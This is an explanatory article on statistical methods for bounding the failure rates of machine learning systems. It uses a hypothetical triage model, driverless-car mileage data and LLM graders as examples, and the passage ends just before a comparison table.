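# Bounding the failure rates of machine learning systems when their errors are only partly known

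## What is a failure rate, and what does it mean to bound one?

A failure rate is the probability that one use of a system, drawn from a stated population of uses, ends in failure. Nobody knows this probability exactly for a complex system, because testers see a limited number of cases, developers may publish only an average, and real cases may differ from test cases. Bounding a failure rate means giving a figure that the rate does not exceed (an upper bound) or does not fall below (a lower bound), under stated assumptions and, if the figure comes from a sample, at a stated confidence level.

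Most of the methods come from reliability engineering and statistical quality control. Reliability engineering, as Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) describe it in *Tutorial*, seeks to ensure that a product, such as a bridge or a nuclear plant, performs as intended, without failure and within specified limits. Statistical quality control grew up in factories, where inspectors cannot examine every item and so accept or reject a batch based on a sample. Both suited physical parts, which wear out or break at random and which a manufacturer can test by the thousand. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, however, call software "pure design": its unreliability always comes from design faults, which every copy of a program shares. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had already noted that the standard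 hardware calculations ignore design faults altogether, and that digital systems lack continuity. A program that handles one input correctly may therefore fail on a very similar one, whereas an engineer can count on a beam that holds ten tonnes to hold nine.

Learned models share these difficulties, and they also lack the written specification that an ordinary component has. A set of training examples specifies them instead, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that such a specification is always incomplete. The report also finds that learned components have significant error rates.

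Civil aviation has long set numerical failure limits for hardware but not for software, according to Pai (2025) in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. For software, the industry requires more rigorous development the more severe the possible harm. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, expects regulators to require numerical limits for learned components as well.

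### An invented example

In this invented example, a model reads the records of patients arriving at an emergency department and flags some as safe to wait. Each patient assessed counts as one use, and a use is a failure if the model flags a patient who needed urgent care. The required rate, which is the highest failure rate the hospital allows, is 1 in 10,000. The developers trained the model on pooled records from several hospitals. They have 30,000 further cases for testing, 10,000 from each of three hospitals, and doctors have established whether the patient in each case needed urgent care.

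The failure rate depends on how the requirement is worded. A model that flagged nobody would never fail in this sense but would be useless, so the failure rate measures one kind of harm, and the model's benefit has to be measured separately. The rate also depends on the denominator. If the model flags half of all patients, counting failures per flagged patient instead of per patient would double the rate without changing what happens to anyone. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to be explicit.

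### The failure rate as a weighted sum

How often a model fails depends on which cases it receives. Engineers describe these with an operational profile, which is the probability distribution of cases in real use. In Musa's (1999) example of a telephone system, the profile lists each operation with its probability, such as 0.15 for a fax call and 0.18 for one common type of answered voice call.

Write p(x) for the probability of case x under the profile, and let F(x) equal 1 if the model fails on that case and 0 if it does not. Then

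failure rate = Σ p(x) · F(x), summed over all cases x.

A case here means a patient's record together with their true condition, since two patients with identical records may differ in whether they need urgent care. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, interpret the result as the long-run frequency of failures among inputs drawn independently from the profile. They treat it as the classifier counterpart of the "probability of failure on demand" that engineers have long used for protection systems.

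It may seem odd to give a probability of failure to something deterministic. A model that no longer learns returns the same output whenever it receives the same input, so F(x) is fixed for every case. Littlewood and Strigini's answer for software carries over to learned models. The chance lies in which inputs arrive next, and in the testers' ignorance of which untested inputs would produce a failure. (If a model chooses its outputs partly at random, F(x) becomes a probability between 0 and 1 and the formula otherwise stands.)

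The formula implies that a model has a failure rate only relative to a profile. Suppose two hospitals use the same triage model, which fails on 5 in 10,000 patients over the age of 80 and on 0.5 in 10,000 of everyone else. At a city hospital where one patient in ten is over 80, the failure rate per 10,000 patients is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, just within the required rate. At a hospital in a retirement town where three in ten are over 80, it is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.85, well above the required rate.

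A hospital can also narrow the population of uses. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, counts failures only among inputs that satisfy stated assumptions about the setting. One such assumption could be a rule that the triage model may assess only patients under 80. If staff followed the rule, the failure rate would fall to 0.5 in 10,000 at both hospitals.

### Units, and where a required rate comes from

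Some systems have no natural "use" to count. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) choose a unit that suits what the system does: failures per hour for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, failures per demand for a shutdown system that acts only in an emergency, and the chance of a failure-free mission where a mission has a natural length. They suggest that a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour for flight controls, because the risk is concentrated at take-off and landing. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021), Hong, Lian and colleagues prefer miles driven as the unit for self-driving cars.

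Failure rates in different units cannot be compared directly. Civil aviation has the best-known requirement in the field, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even this rate leaves a chance of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Some nuclear reactor protection systems have a requirement of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, the same figure as the triage model's, but a reactor seldom makes such a demand. An emergency department with 200 patients a day would use the model 10,000 times in 50 days, and at exactly the required rate the model would average about seven failures a year.

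The choice of unit can also make a limit look much easier or harder to meet. Pai's example is a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The detector takes 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if it is detected in at least 6. Pai can therefore set the limit for a single image at 1 miss in 10, which is 500 times looser than the limit for the whole operation. This looser limit assumes that misses on different images are independent.

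Dong and colleagues list several principles already used to set the required failure rate. British law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and the US Food and Drug Administration applies a similar test of equivalence to new medical devices. For many systems with learned components, Dong and colleagues consider average human performance a promising basis for the target. Such a target can be quite modest. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. In the triage example, the figure of 1 in 10,000 is stipulated.

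### Estimates, confidence bounds and worst cases

Suppose the triage model fails on 3 of its 30,000 test cases, and assume for now that these cases are a random sample from the operational profile. The point estimate of the failure rate is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000, which equals the required rate. A point estimate is the most natural single guess, but it doesn't show how far off it might be. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) note in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* that the accuracy figures developers usually report for classifiers are point estimates. These figures also rely on the assumption that the test set represents real use.

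A confidence bound accounts for chance in which cases were sampled. For 3 failures in 30,000 cases, the standard upper bound at 95% confidence is about 2.6 in 10,000, and the lower bound is about 0.3 in 10,000. Here, 95% confidence means that if testers repeatedly drew fresh samples, at least 95% of the upper bounds they computed would be at or above the true rate. The hospital needs an upper bound at or below 1 in 10,000 to certify the model, or a lower bound above 1 in 10,000 to show that it fails too often. It has neither, so the test has not settled whether the model's failure rate is acceptable.

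A worst-case bound is the highest failure rate compatible with a set of stated facts. In the earlier example, the failure rate was 5 in 10,000 for patients over 80 and 0.5 in 10,000 for the other age group. If nobody knows the age mix at the next hospital, the worst-case bound there is 5 in 10,000, which the failure rate would reach only if every patient were over 80. This bound has no confidence level because it does not rely on sampling, and it can be wrong only if one of the stated facts is wrong. However, a worst-case bound may be far above any failure rate that is likely to occur, and with no facts at all it is 1. In practice, people often combine worst-case and confidence bounds, for example by using confidence bounds from a test as the failure rates for the age groups.

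A bound that holds "under stated assumptions" can depend heavily on them, as work by Zhao and colleagues shows. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells (250 by 250 in a two-dimensional toy problem) and estimate, for each cell, the probability that a future input lands there and the probability that the classifier errs on such an input. The sum of the error probabilities, weighted by the input probabilities, estimates the failure rate, and adding a margin proportional to the estimate's standard deviation gives an upper bound. The method needs a true label for every cell, including cells that contain no data. For those, they take a vote among the classifier's own predictions, assuming that it does better than chance in every cell. If the classifier is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote will produce the wrong label and the bound will not count those failures.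 Zhao and colleagues present this approach as a compromise forced by the lack of labelled data.

### Four ways in which errors can be partly known

The most common kind of partial knowledge is a finite sample. The hospital knows exactly how the triage model did on 30,000 patients but can't directly observe how it will do on the next one. Burton therefore calls the measured failure rate a proxy for the real one. The proxy's quality depends on the number of cases and how testers chose them.

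Sometimes the evidence is only a summary. A vendor might release only the model's average failure rate across three equally busy hospitals, say 1 in 10,000. The rate at any one hospital could then be as high as 3 in 10,000, if the rate at the other two were zero, but no higher. Prior beliefs can be incomplete in a similar way. An engineer may be 90% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, based on how the developers built and checked the model, but have no opinion about how likely each lower rate is. Zhao and colleagues consider even this sort of prior knowledge hard to obtain for deep learning.

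Errors may also be well known on the test distribution but unknown in use, where the inputs can differ from those tested. This difference is called distribution shift. Saria and Subbaswamy describe a model that learned to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays at one hospital, where it performed well, but did significantly worse at two other hospital networks. More test cases from the original hospital would have tightened the bound for that hospital but would not have made it more accurate elsewhere. Burton doubts that anyone can fully characterise the distribution of inputs for a system as complex as an automated car. If so, every failure rate measured for such a system describes, to some extent, the wrong population.

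Finally, engineers may know how often each component fails but not how often several fail together. Suppose the hospital adds a nurse's check, and the model and the nurse each miss 1 in 100 urgent patients. Given only those rates, both could miss the same patient in 1 of 10,000 urgent cases (if their misses are independent), 1 of 100 (if they miss the same patients), or none (if their misses never coincide). Pai's sign detector has the same problem. If its misses are independent, at a rate of 1 in 10 per image, the chance that it misses 7 or more of 12 images, and therefore misses the sign, is about 5 in 100,000. If glare or a dirty lens spoiled all 12 images whenever it spoiled one, the chance would be 1 in 10.

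### Heterogeneous data

Data are heterogeneous when they come from sources or groups, such as hospitals, users or languages, whose distributions differ. The triage model's records might be heterogeneous because one hospital treats many older patients and another treats many road accident victims, or because the hospitals record the same symptoms differently. People often confuse two roles that such data can play.

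Heterogeneity in the training data affects which errors the model makes, which is the F(x) in the formula. Learning methods usually minimise the average error over all the records. According to the National Academies report, they tend to do this by accepting worse performance on rare cases in exchange for better performance on common ones. A group that supplies few of the records may therefore have a high failure rate. But more varied records can also help by covering cases that a single hospital seldom sees, so heterogeneity alone is not evidence that a model is unreliable.

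In evaluation, heterogeneous data affect what testers can learn about errors the model already makes. With the 30,000 triage cases, testers can estimate a separate failure rate for each of the three hospitals, which they couldn't do with a sample of the same size from one hospital. But the pooled rate weights the hospitals equally, so it describes a population in which each supplies a third of the patients. If one hospital treats most of the patients, testers have to reweight the three results to estimate the overall failure rate in use.

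## How many tests does a claim about the failure rate need?

Suppose the triage model gets through n test cases without a failure. Assume for now that the cases are an independent random sample from the operational profile, that the model stays the same, and that doctors recognise every failure. If the true failure rate is p, each case passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises, and the value of p at which it reaches 5% is the upper bound at 95% confidence:

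(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. For 30,000 clean tests it gives 1 in 10,000, the hospital's required rate (the exact minimum is 29,956 tests). At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and the hospital would need about 46,000 clean tests. The number of tests needed is also inversely proportional to the required rate. A rate of 1 in a million would require 3 million cases, which an emergency department with 200 patients a day would take 41 years to see.

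The 95% is not the probability that the failure rate is below the bound. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that such a probability requires a prior belief about the rate, and that this prior can also reduce the number of tests needed.

### When some tests fail

With x failures in n tests, the upper bound is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%. The lower bound is the rate at which x or more failures would have a probability of 5%. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k cases from n, the two bounds solve

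- upper bound: Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to x;
- lower bound: the same sum over k from x to n = 0.05.

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published these bounds in 1934. The equations have no simple solution when x is above zero, but any statistics package can solve them. The results for 30,000 tests of the triage model are as follows.

| Failures in 30,000 tests | Lower bound, per 10,000 | Upper bound, per 10,000 |
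|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 2.58 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 3.95 |
| 7 | 1.10 | 4.38 |

Only a run with no failures certifies the model. Seven or more failures would show that it fails too often, and one to six would be inconclusive.

Each bound in the table has its own 95% confidence. Many published intervals instead split the 5% between the two ends, which raises the upper bound after n tests with no failures from about 3/n to about 3.7/n. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues use this two-sided form in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026). They give a language model one fixed prompt, draw many responses, and have a classifier label each response harmful or harmless, so a "use" is one response to that prompt. They saw no harmful responses at a less random setting, and the lower bound stayed at zero. At a more random setting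 they saw four, and the bounds jumped as each appeared. Because a lower bound based on ordinary sampling gives no information about a rare failure until the first one appears, they go on to search for harmful responses deliberately.

When a system's operation doesn't divide naturally into separate uses, testers count failures over hours or miles. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of none in T miles is e^(−rT), and the upper bound on r after T miles without a failure is 3/T. After one, two or three failures, the bound is 4.74/T, 6.30/T or 7.75/T. This is the Poisson version of the same calculation, and the two agree almost exactly when failures are rare.

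### From a bound to an acceptance plan

A hospital that intends to act on test results should choose a plan beforehand: run n tests and accept the model if at most c fail. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a model that is too unreliable, and the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting one that is reliable enough. A plan's operating characteristic is the probability that it accepts a model at each possible true failure rate. The three plans below all have a consumer's risk of about 5% for a model whose failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000.

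| True failure rate, per 10,000 | 30,000 tests, no failures allowed | 47,400 tests, one allowed | 63,000 tests, two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 75% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

The first plan needs the fewest tests, but it often rejects good models. A model with a tenth of the allowed failure rate still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 tests, and the hospital would then reject it. Allowing one failure cuts this producer's risk to 8%. Allowing two cuts it to under 3%, but requires more than twice as many tests as the first plan.

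None of the three plans is much use for a model that is only slightly better than required. To have a 90% chance of accepting a model with half the required failure rate, while keeping the consumer's risk at 5%, the hospital would need about 255,000 tests and would have to allow up to 17 failures. A developer who wants to pass a test of practical size therefore has to build a model several times better than the requirement.

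The plan also has to cover what happens after a failed test. Suppose a vendor whose model sits exactly at the required rate fails the 30,000-case test, draws a fresh set of cases and tries again. Each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is about 23%. A hospital that saw only the passing test would wrongly believe it had 95% confidence.

### Testing in stages

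Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out the economics of such plans for factory inspection, beginning with a paper in 1929. Their method runs roughly as follows:

1. The buyer names the worst proportion of defective items it will tolerate in a batch, and a consumer's risk, for which Dodge and Romig used 10%.
2. For each allowed number of failures c, the inspector finds the sample size that meets this risk.
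3. From the factory's usual defect rate, the inspector works out how often each plan would reject a batch. A rejected batch then has to go through full inspection, item by item.
4. The inspector picks the plan with the least total inspection on average.

The second step applies directly to the triage model, but the third does not. Inspectors can sort a rejected batch and remove the bad items, but nobody can identify in advance the patients on whom a model would fail. The hospital would instead have to send a rejected model back or have a clinician check every output in use.

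Dodge and Romig's later tables also included double sampling, in which a borderline first sample leads to a second. For the triage model, one such plan starts with 33,000 tests. The hospital accepts the model if there are no failures and rejects it if there are two or more. If there is exactly one, it runs 22,300 more tests and accepts the model only if all of them pass. The consumer's risk is still 5%. A model ten times better than required passes 91% of the time, about as often as under the single-sample plan that allows one failure, but testing it takes about 38,300 tests on average instead of 47,400. The first sample has to exceed 30,000 because the model gets two chances to pass. If the hospital ran 30,000 tests and, after seeing one failure, decided to add another 17,400, the consumer's risk would rise to 7.6%.

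In 1945 Abraham Wald extended this idea with the sequential probability ratio test, which allows a decision after every case. The tester chooses two failure rates, one unacceptable and one clearly good, and tracks the probability of the results so far under the good rate divided by their probability under the unacceptable rate. This ratio starts at 1. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 10,000 and the good rate is 1 in 100,000, each clean test multiplies the ratio by about 1.00009, because passing is slightly more likely for a good model, and each failure divides it by ten. The hospital accepts the model when the ratio reaches 20 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 0.08.

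The ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 if the model's failure rate is the unacceptable one, and at most an 8% chance of falling to 0.08 if the rate is the good one. The hospital accepts the model after about 33,300 tests without a failure, and each failure adds about 25,600 tests to that number. It rejects the model if two failures occur within the first 23,100 tests, or three within the first 48,700.

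A model at the good rate passes about 97% of the time and needs about 41,800 tests on average, a third fewer than the 63,000-test plan with similar risks. A model at exactly the unacceptable rate needs about 23,000. These are averages, and an unlucky run can need many more tests. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, deal with this by fixing the pool of test items in advance and specifying a fallback test in case the pool runs out before the evidence reaches either threshold.

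### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

Staged testing saves a fraction of the cases, but the number needed still grows in proportion to 1/p, which makes testing impractical when the required rate is very low. Littlewood and Strigini's paper, already mentioned, and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA both made this argument in 1993 about software for aircraft and other systems on which lives depend. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets civil aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years of testing on a single copy. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 342 years.

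Service experience doesn't accumulate fast enough either. Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years accumulates about 100 million hours, a thirtieth of what the claim needs, so the fleet would retire long before its record could support the claim. Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if all we know about a system is that it has run without failure for some period, it has only about an even chance of surviving for the same period again. A thousand hours without failure therefore support a claim about roughly the next thousand hours, but provide little evidence about a million.

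Both papers concluded that nobody can demonstrate this level of reliability by running the software and counting failures, but they did not show that software can't reach it. Zhao and colleagues note that evidence from design and verification might let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but that combining it with test results in a statistically sound way remains an open question. They expect this to be harder for learned models, because most established methods for verifying conventional software don't work on them.

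### Driverless cars

The best-known calculation for self-driving cars is in *Driving to safety*, where Kalra and Paddock (2016), two RAND researchers, asked how many miles of test driving it would take to demonstrate that the cars are reliable. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a rate no higher than that with 95% confidence, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure, according to the summary in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take over 12 years to drive that far. Fortune (2016) reported that the most any developer had logged at the time was about 1.3 million miles.

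Showing an improvement takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20% lower death rate takes 5 billion miles, but objects that RAND and others used a Gaussian approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. For a fleet 20% safer than human drivers, with deaths at exactly its expected rate, an exact Poisson calculation gives about 6.4 billion miles, over a quarter more, with about 56 deaths.

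Ten years later, one company has nearly covered the distance in the 275-million-mile calculation. Waymo reports that its driverless taxi service had driven 271.3 million miles in five US urban areas by the end of June 2026. It compares its rate for each type of crash with a benchmark for human drivers, adjusted for where its cars drive. The table shows these rates, the crash counts implied by the published percentages, and the resulting upper bounds at 95% confidence.

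| Crash outcome | Human benchmark, per million miles | Driverless crashes | Driverless rate, per million miles | Upper bound, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | about 183 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | about 80 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | about 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

In each row, the upper bound is far below the human rate. Far fewer miles would have been enough, because these outcomes are much more common than deaths. Without any crashes, it would take under a million miles to match the benchmark for injuries and about 14 million to match the one for serious injuries.

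For fatal crashes, though, Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it counts them only as part of wider categories. The table still allows a rough upper bound on their rate. Even if none of the three or so crashes in the last row was fatal, the bound would be 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, just above the 1.09 in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. If all three were fatal, it would be 2.9. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) puts the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so the fleet must have passed 275 million miles in July. That would be enough only if there had been no fatal crashes. One fatal crash, even if another driver caused it, raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and a second raises it to 578 million.

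Comparing these figures with 1.09 is also loose, because 1.09 is a rate of deaths, not crashes, and covers all US roads. Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or vehicles. By Waymo's figures, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that compared its crashed vehicles with the national number of crashes would make its fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

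### How far to trust the comparison

The figures in the table come from the company that benefits from them, although it publishes the underlying data and has had its method peer reviewed. A separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS researchers read the crash reports and kept those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places and years. Allowing for chance in the count of 64, the reduction is still at least about 60%. Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to the company's figure.

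The institute's researchers had to make judgements that a statistical bound doesn't cover. They excluded about a quarter of the reported incidents, for instance because the automation was off or no real crash had occurred, and judged that only 22% of the rest were serious enough for a person to report. For human drivers, IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo raises its benchmark for any injury by assuming that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. The result for injuries doesn't depend on this adjustment, because without it the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, still more than three times the driverless upper bound.

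The choice of human drivers is more contestable. Infobae cites critics who object that the average human-driven fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 90% fewer bodily injury claims than for recent human-driven models. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, and the results were still under peer review. Infobae also reports a complaint from Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations that play down unusual cases and minor incidents.

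The mileage is now ample for claims about the rates of injuries and serious injuries on surface streets in these cities, but too small for claims about deaths. It doesn't cover freeways, which the comparison leaves out, or snow, which these cities seldom get.

### What the calculation assumes

All of these bounds assume that the test cases are independent and represent real use. Cases are not independent if, for example, many records come from the same few patients. If the cases do not represent real use, adding more of them will only make a wrong bound look more precise.

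The model must also stay unchanged. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, covers only models that finish learning before they enter service. Many real systems keep changing after that. If the triage vendor released a new version every month, a hospital with 200 patients a day would see about 6,000 cases per version. Even a month without failures would only bound that version's failure rate at 5 in 10,000, unless the vendor could show that the evidence from earlier versions still applied.

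Waymo pools driverless miles from many software releases, because splitting them would leave too few for each, and relies on a separate internal process to approve each release. The resulting failure rate is therefore an average over past releases, weighted by miles driven. It is good evidence that the approval process has worked so far, but it doesn't bound the failure rate of the current release.

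Zhao and colleagues partly defend pooling. They argue that if a simple safety subsystem that doesn't learn catches most of the dangerous errors, the failure rate of the whole car may stay roughly constant while the learned parts change. They call this only a first approximation, since retraining changes which errors the subsystem has to catch. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, a co-author of their paper agreed with Koopman that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong. The co-author still finds the rule of three useful as a check on overconfidence. On that view, it is more trustworthy for rejecting claims than for accepting them, because if a claim fails even under the most favourable assumptions, the evidence is certainly too thin.

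### When the grader misses failures

The last assumption is that every failure is recognised, but a reviewer may miss some. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of failures and raises no false alarms. The rate of detected failures is then 0.8p, where p is the true failure rate. A clean run of 30,000 tests bounds the detected rate at 1 in 10,000. Dividing by 0.8 gives a bound of 1.25 in 10,000 on the true rate, so the model no longer qualifies. The hospital could compensate by raising the number of clean tests to about 37,500.

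This correction assumes that the 80% is known exactly, but in practice testers have to measure it. If the grader caught 80 of 100 known failures, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 71%. Allowing for uncertainty in both the grader and the test, with 95% confidence overall, raises the bound to about 1.7 in 10,000. Finding 100 known failures is also hard. At 1 failure in 10,000 cases, testers would need to check about a million cases carefully. They could create artificial failures instead, but a grader may detect these more easily than natural ones.

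The problem matters more now that developers use language models as graders. Ham and colleagues cite work on 11 such judges, which found that an apologetic or wordy style could substantially change whether a judge rated a response as safe. Nazeri and colleagues assume a reliable grader, which they call a safety oracle and which may itself be a trained classifier, so their bounds apply to the responses that the grader labels harmful. If the grader misses some harmful responses, a lower bound remains valid but an upper bound may be too low. If it instead labels some safe responses harmful, the upper bound remains valid but the lower bound may be too high.

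*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that researchers who run statistical tests directly on AI grades report differences that don't exist more often than they should. Close agreement between the AI grader and people, a common defence, is not enough to prevent this. For many common measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A measure of agreement shows how often two graders match, but not whether the AI's errors lean in one direction. Such one-sided errors distort comparisons, and a larger sample doesn't average them out.

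Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, a method that allows for bias in the AI grader. The AI grades every case, and people grade a random subset. The average human grade minus the average AI grade in the subset estimates the bias, and adding this difference to the AI's average grade over all cases corrects for it. The confidence interval includes the extra uncertainty from using a small subset.

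Ham and colleagues combine human and AI grading within a version of Wald's test. Each item can be graded by the AI, by a person, or by the AI first and then a person if the AI's grade leaves enough doubt to justify the cost. Each grade updates the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses by an amount that depends on how reliable that kind of grade is. If the AI's error pattern is unknown, the procedure estimates it from a pilot sample graded by both the AI and people, and adds a margin for errors in that estimate. In their simulations, this cut costs by up to 39% compared with the cheaper of using only people or only the AI. The savings were largest when human grading was neither very cheap nor very expensive.

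These methods help less when failures are as rare as the hospital requires. Suppose the AI grader passes all 30,000 triage cases, and doctors recheck a random 3,000 of them and find nothing wrong. Without further information about the grader, failures could still make up as much as 3/3,000, or 10 in 10,000, of the cases it passed. That is ten times the required rate and no better than testing 3,000 cases with doctors alone. To certify a rate of 1 in 10,000 with less human grading, the hospital needs evidence that the AI grader catches most real failures, so it needs a supply of real failures to test the grader on.

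## What can be bounded when only the average, spread or shape of the errors is known?

The tests described so far record only whether each case passed or failed. For many systems, though, an error has a size, such as milligrams of a dose or metres of distance, and a failure is an error that reaches a stated limit. Pass/fail testing counts an error just inside the limit the same as no error. Testers who know how large the errors usually are might be able to bound the failure rate with far fewer cases.

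Suppose the hospital adds a second model, which estimates how many minutes each patient can safely wait. The error is the number of minutes by which the model overstates the safe wait, or zero if it doesn't. An error of 60 minutes or more is a failure, and the required rate is again 1 in 10,000. The vendor says the average error is 3 minutes.

### The worst distribution that fits the facts

Many distributions of errors have an average of 3 minutes. The general way to find the worst-case bound is to consider all of them and pick the one with the most probability at or beyond the limit. The one with the least probability there gives a lower bound. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) developed this into a general procedure for certifying engineered systems.

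They explain the simplest case with a seesaw that balances at the average. Someone has a pound of modelling dough and wants to put as much of it as possible at or beyond the limit without tipping the seesaw. The best plan is to put that dough exactly at the limit, where it has the least leverage, and the rest at zero, where it has the most. For the waiting-time model, this means that a fraction p of patients have an error of 60 minutes and everyone else has none. The average is then 60p, which has to equal 3, so p is 1 in 20. In general,

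failure rate ≤ average error / limit.

Suppose a model's average error is 3 minutes per patient, and errors of 60 minutes or more must occur in at most 1 in 10,000 patients. Markov's inequality, which holds for any error that can't be negative, bounds the failure rate at 3/60, or 1 in 20. That is 500 times the required rate. To certify the model from its average alone, the vendor would need an average error of 0.006 minutes, or about a third of a second. The lower bound on the failure rate is zero, because every patient might have an error of exactly 3 minutes, so an average below the limit can't show that a system fails too often.

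Owhadi and colleagues prove that for a large class of problems, the worst case among all possible distributions involves only a few distinct values. In one of their examples, a steel ball is fired at a steel plate, and failure means that the ball doesn't go through. If engineers know the formula for the size of the hole and a range for the average size, they need to consider at most two values each for the plate's thickness, the angle and the speed, which a computer can do. The constraints can also include limits on variables or further statistics, as in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains* (2025).

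### Adding the spread

Suppose the vendor also reports a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 9.5 minutes. The limit is 57 minutes above the average, which is 6 standard deviations. If v is this margin in standard deviations, Cantelli's inequality states that

failure rate ≤ 1 / (1 + v²).

To prove the bound, let Z be the error measured in standard deviations from the average, so that Z has an average of 0 and Z² has an average of 1. The quantity ((1 + vZ)/(1 + v²))² is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever Z reaches v, so its average is at least the probability that Z reaches v. Multiplying out the square shows that this average is (1 + v²)/(1 + v²)², which is 1/(1 + v²).

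The bound for the waiting-time model is 1 in 37, and only one distribution reaches it. Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022) show in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* that in this distribution Z equals v with probability 1/(1 + v²) and −1/v otherwise. One patient in 37 would have an error of 60 minutes, and the other 36 would have errors of about 1.4 minutes. These errors have the average of 3 minutes and standard deviation of 9.5 minutes that the vendor reported, so nobody could lower the bound without more information.

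Knowing the spread lowers the bound only from 5% to 2.7%. To reach 1 in 10,000, the limit would have to be about 100 standard deviations above the average. With an average error of 3 minutes, the standard deviation could then be no more than 34 seconds. If the limit is low, the spread may not help at all. For errors that can't be negative, *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables* (2016) notes that Markov's bound is the best possible until the limit exceeds the average by more than the squared standard deviation divided by the average. In the example, the limit would have to exceed 33 minutes before the spread helped.

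### Adding the shape

Real errors seldom take just two values. They often have a single peak, with one size of error the most common and others steadily rarer on either side. Ion and colleagues prove that for single-peaked errors and any margin above about 1.3 standard deviations, Cantelli's bound can be multiplied by 4/9. In the worst single-peaked distribution for the waiting-time model, 96% of patients have an error of 1.4 minutes, and the rest have errors spread evenly between 1.4 and 89 minutes. A third of the remaining patients, or 1.2% of all patients, have errors beyond the limit.

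The table compares these bounds with the normal distribution (the bell curve). The bottom three rows are worst cases, and the last column gives the margin needed for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

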